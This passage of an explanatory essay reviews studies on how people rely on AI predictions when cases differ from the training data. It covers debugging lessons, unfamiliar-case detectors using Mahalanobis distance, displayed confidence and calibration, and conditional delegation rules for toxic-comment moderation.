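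*To Err Is AI!* (He, Bharos and Gadiraju, 2024) tested a more hands-on lesson. Its 234 participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or came from people who had never stayed at the hotel. They first judged each review alone. They then saw the AI's answer, with highlights on the words that had most influenced it, and could change their own. After ten reviews, 177 participants debugged the system on eight more, half of which the AI had got wrong. They corrected the highlighting, said whether the AI's answer was right, and then learned whether it was. The other participants judged the same eight reviews without feedback, and everyone then judged a final ten.

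He and colleagues measured how often people switched to the AI's answer when it was right and they had been wrong, and how often they kept their own answer when they had been right and the AI was wrong. If people simply relied on the AI less, the first rate would fall and the second would rise. The table shows the results for the people who did the debugging.

| | Before debugging | After debugging |
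|---|---|---|
| Switched to the AI's answer after disagreeing with it | 34% | 28% |
| Switched when the AI was right and they were wrong | 38% | 30% |
| Kept their answer when they were right and the AI was wrong | 64% | 61% |
| Final accuracy | 67% | 63% |

Reliance fell, and people became no better at rejecting wrong advice. Most of them needed to rely on the AI more, since it was right on eight of every ten reviews in the main task, but participants guessed that it had been right on about six. The researchers suggest that seeing the AI's weaknesses early discouraged people from relying on it. Switching fell furthest, from 39% to 29%, in the group that saw the AI's worst examples first.

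But the debugging may not have caused the decline. When He and colleagues compared the changes across the groups, including the one that did no debugging, they found no significant difference. The sessions lasted 51 minutes on average, so tiredness may have contributed.

The reviews also came from the dataset that the researchers had used to train and test the model, so the experiment doesn't show how debugging affects people's reliance on the model in unfamiliar cases. To improve that reliance, debugging would have to teach people which kinds of case the model gets wrong, which is hard to do with eight examples. Liu and colleagues tested interactive explanations that let people explore a model more freely, but these didn't help people reject its wrong predictions either.

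### Flagging unfamiliar cases

A system can also tell people which cases are unfamiliar. The simplest check is whether each feature falls within its range in the training data. This can miss odd combinations, such as the small apartment with three bathrooms, because the training data may include other apartments that small and others with three bathrooms.

A common way to detect such combinations is the Mahalanobis distance:

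d(x) = √[(x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)]

Here x is the list of a case's features, μ is the list of their averages in the training data, and Σ describes how much the features vary and how closely they vary together. Suppose floor area and number of bathrooms have a correlation of 0.8. An apartment that is two standard deviations above average on both gets a distance of 2.1. An apartment with the same number of bathrooms but a floor area one standard deviation below average gets 4.8, even though its floor area is closer to the average.

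For images and sounds, a detector can apply the same formula to the values that each layer of a neural network computes, and measure the distance to the nearest class of training examples. Park, Awadalla and colleagues (2021) tested this method in *Reliable and Trustworthy Machine Learning for Health Using Dataset Shift Detection*, on models that classify skin lesions, lung sounds and Parkinson's tremors. They measured how many unfamiliar inputs each detector caught while letting 95% of familiar ones pass.

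The skin model diagnosed every photograph of a face as a vascular lesion, and the detector flagged all of these photographs as unfamiliar. On a second collection of skin lesions, the model's accuracy was 74%, down from 92% on the first, but the detector flagged only 10% of the images, not much more than the 5% of familiar images it flagged by mistake. Another detector, which used correlations between the network's internal features, flagged 26%. On a second set of lung recordings, the model's accuracy fell from 78.5% to 2.1%, and each detector flagged less than half of the recordings. Both flagged nearly all the recordings in a second Parkinson's dataset.

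Park and colleagues classify these second collections as covariate or label shift. A label shift is a change in how common each answer is. So the detectors had difficulty identifying two of the three datasets closest to the problem Chiang and Yin studied, but they easily caught inputs that nobody should have given the model.

To see how people would use such a detector, Park and colleagues converted its output into a score from 0 to 100 and showed it to 192 people recruited online. Each person saw 24 simulated results, half of them with the score, and said how much they trusted each result and whether they would make a medical decision based on it. People trusted results more when the score was high and less when it was low. Their willingness to act on the results changed in the same way, but by less. The score therefore made participants more selective, which a general warning would not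 have done.

However, they were answering about hypothetical decisions and other people's data, and the study did not measure whether their decisions became more accurate. The scores could also do harm when the detector fails, because Park and colleagues scaled them so that any input that passed the detector got at least 90. About nine in ten images from the second skin collection would therefore have received a high score, and people would probably have trusted the model's diagnoses more than if they had seen no score.

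In *Warnings and Endorsements*, a recent paper in *Manufacturing & Service Operations Management*, DosSantos DiSorbo, Ferreira and colleagues measured the quality of people's final answers. Participants could adjust an AI's predictions for familiar and unfamiliar cases, and the researchers expected them to adjust the two kinds too similarly. For example, suppose a model prices suburban houses $5,000 too low and farmhouses $45,000 too low. If an agent sees equal numbers of each and adds $25,000 to every price, her prices will be right on average, but each will be off by $20,000.

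In the first experiment, people who saw both kinds of case were 143% to 176% further from the best possible prediction than people who saw only one kind. This is milder than Chiang and Yin's 2021 finding that people relied on the model more for unfamiliar cases.

The second experiment added messages about the cases. A warning that a case's features were unlike the training data reduced people's distance from the best prediction by 35% on average. An endorsement saying the features were typical reduced it by 28%, and the two together reduced it by 49%. This is good evidence that people got better at judging when to rely on the model, because making bigger adjustments in every case could not have brought them that much closer. But if participants started as far off as those in the first experiment who saw both kinds of case, they would still have been 24% to 41% further off than people who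 saw only one kind.

The messages also helped in a third experiment, which included cases only slightly outside the range of the training data. This is encouraging because Park and colleagues' detectors often struggled with small shifts. But the messages were based on feature values, which a computer can easily compare with the training data. Deciding whether a photograph of a skin lesion is unusual is much harder.

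### Showing the model's confidence

A model can also estimate the chance that its answer is right. If the estimates are well calibrated, answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time, and a person can compare that figure with their own chance of being right. Ruth would have the figure she needs for farmhouses if the model's confidence fell to 60% on them.

A model's confidence may not fall under covariate shift. It comes from the same patterns as the model's answers, and training does little to lower it for kinds of cases that are missing from the training data. Suppose the agency's model has learned that larger suburban houses are more likely to sell for over $400,000. Its confidence may be even higher for a farmhouse larger than any house in its training data, even if such farmhouses often sell for less.

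The developer may not find the problem in testing. If the model is 90% confident about every house, its confidence nearly matches its 88.5% accuracy on the original sample but would be 30 percentage points too high on farmhouses.

*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues, 2019) compared several methods of estimating confidence on data increasingly different from the training data. Calibration got worse with every method as the shift grew. Developers often rescale a model's confidence to match its accuracy on held-out data, but this worked well only on similar data. Averaging the predictions of several separately trained models generally worked best under shift.

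People respond to displayed confidence even when that confidence is misplaced. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles, each with five possible answers. Participants answered each puzzle alone, saw advice from a simulated AI that expressed high, medium or low confidence, and could then change their answer. The AI was right on half of the puzzles, while people in a pilot study had solved about 26%.

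The researchers called the AI's confidence calibrated on a puzzle if the AI was right with high confidence or wrong with low confidence. On the eight puzzles where this was so, the AI's advice raised people's accuracy by 20 percentage points. On the seven where the AI was wrong with high confidence or right with low confidence, it raised accuracy by only 2 points.

Every participant saw the same 20 pieces of advice, so these figures don't compare a well-calibrated AI with a badly calibrated one. Someone who obeyed the confidence labels would do well on the first group of puzzles and badly on the second. The experiment does show that people tended to follow labels that were almost useless. The label was a good guide on only eight of the 15 puzzles with high or low confidence, and people would have struggled to notice this because they mostly couldn't solve the puzzles. Fregosi and colleagues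 acknowledge that difficulty or practice may account for part of the gap, since the puzzles differed between the groups and came in a fixed order.

The main danger under covariate shift is a wrong answer given with high confidence. Fregosi and colleagues calculated an index of how often an AI's wrong answers led people to abandon a correct answer of their own. A value of 1 would mean that people abandoned as many correct answers as they kept. The index was 0.46 when the AI was wrong with high confidence and 0.14 when it was wrong with low confidence. People were therefore misled more often when the AI was confident, but they still kept most of their correct answers. Overall accuracy also fell less because participants had few correct answers to lose. Ruth could lose more, because she is right about 65% of farmhouses on her own.

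Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, showed that people sometimes make better decisions when an AI displays more confidence than its accuracy warrants. This exaggeration can compensate for the way people misread probabilities. But if a developer chose the amount of exaggeration using familiar cases, it would add to any overconfidence the model already had on unfamiliar ones.

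### Deciding in advance when the model may act

All these remedies leave people to judge each case as it arrives. Another option is to decide beforehand which cases the model will handle. Some systems learn to make this choice and pass a case to a person when the person is more likely to be right. But they depend on how well the model estimates its own uncertainty, and *Uncertainty-Aware Systems for Human-AI Collaboration* warns that distribution shifts make them worse at choosing who should handle a case. It proposes systems that switch between rules for passing on cases, depending on how uncertain the model is.

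Lai and colleagues instead had people choose when to rely on the model, by asking 240 crowdworkers to write rules for finding toxic comments on social media. Some wrote manual rules, which reported every comment containing a chosen word. Others wrote rules that reported a comment only if it contained the word and the model classified it as toxic. Lai and colleagues call the second approach conditional delegation, because people let the model act only where they expect it to be reliable. Participants could search the comments for a word and read the results before adding a rule, and each had to write at least ten rules.

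The model was trained on Wikipedia comments. Half the participants wrote rules for other Wikipedia comments, and half wrote them for Reddit comments, on which the model was much less accurate. Even when the model reported only the Reddit comments that it rated at least 93% likely to be toxic, about two in five of those comments were not toxic.

The main measure was precision, the share of reported comments that really were toxic. On both sites, the model was more precise with people's rules (conditional delegation) than alone. Conditional delegation also beat the manual rules on Wikipedia, but not on Reddit. There, the average precision of individual rules was about the same with or without the model, and when the researchers applied each person's rules together, one version of conditional delegation did significantly worse than the manual rules.

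In that version, participants saw a list of the words that most often influenced the model. One of them, a common swear word, was a good sign of toxicity on Wikipedia but often harmless on Reddit. More than half of the people who wrote conditional rules for Reddit used it, whether or not they had seen the list, but a rule based on it was not among the ten most popular manual rules. Some slurs, by contrast, were so reliably toxic on Reddit that a rule could report every comment containing them without using the model.

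The gain over the model alone came from better choices about where to rely on it, since people excluded comments that it tended to misjudge. But precision doesn't count the toxic comments that no rule covered, so a moderator could achieve high precision by writing very narrow rules. The change of site may also have involved more than covariate shift, because a word can be an insult in one community and a joke in another.

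This method also works only if people can check the model's answers when they write the rules. Lai and colleagues' participants could read a comment and decide whether it was toxic. An estate agent can't check a price prediction that way, so she would need records of past farmhouse sales to write a sensible rule about when to use the model.
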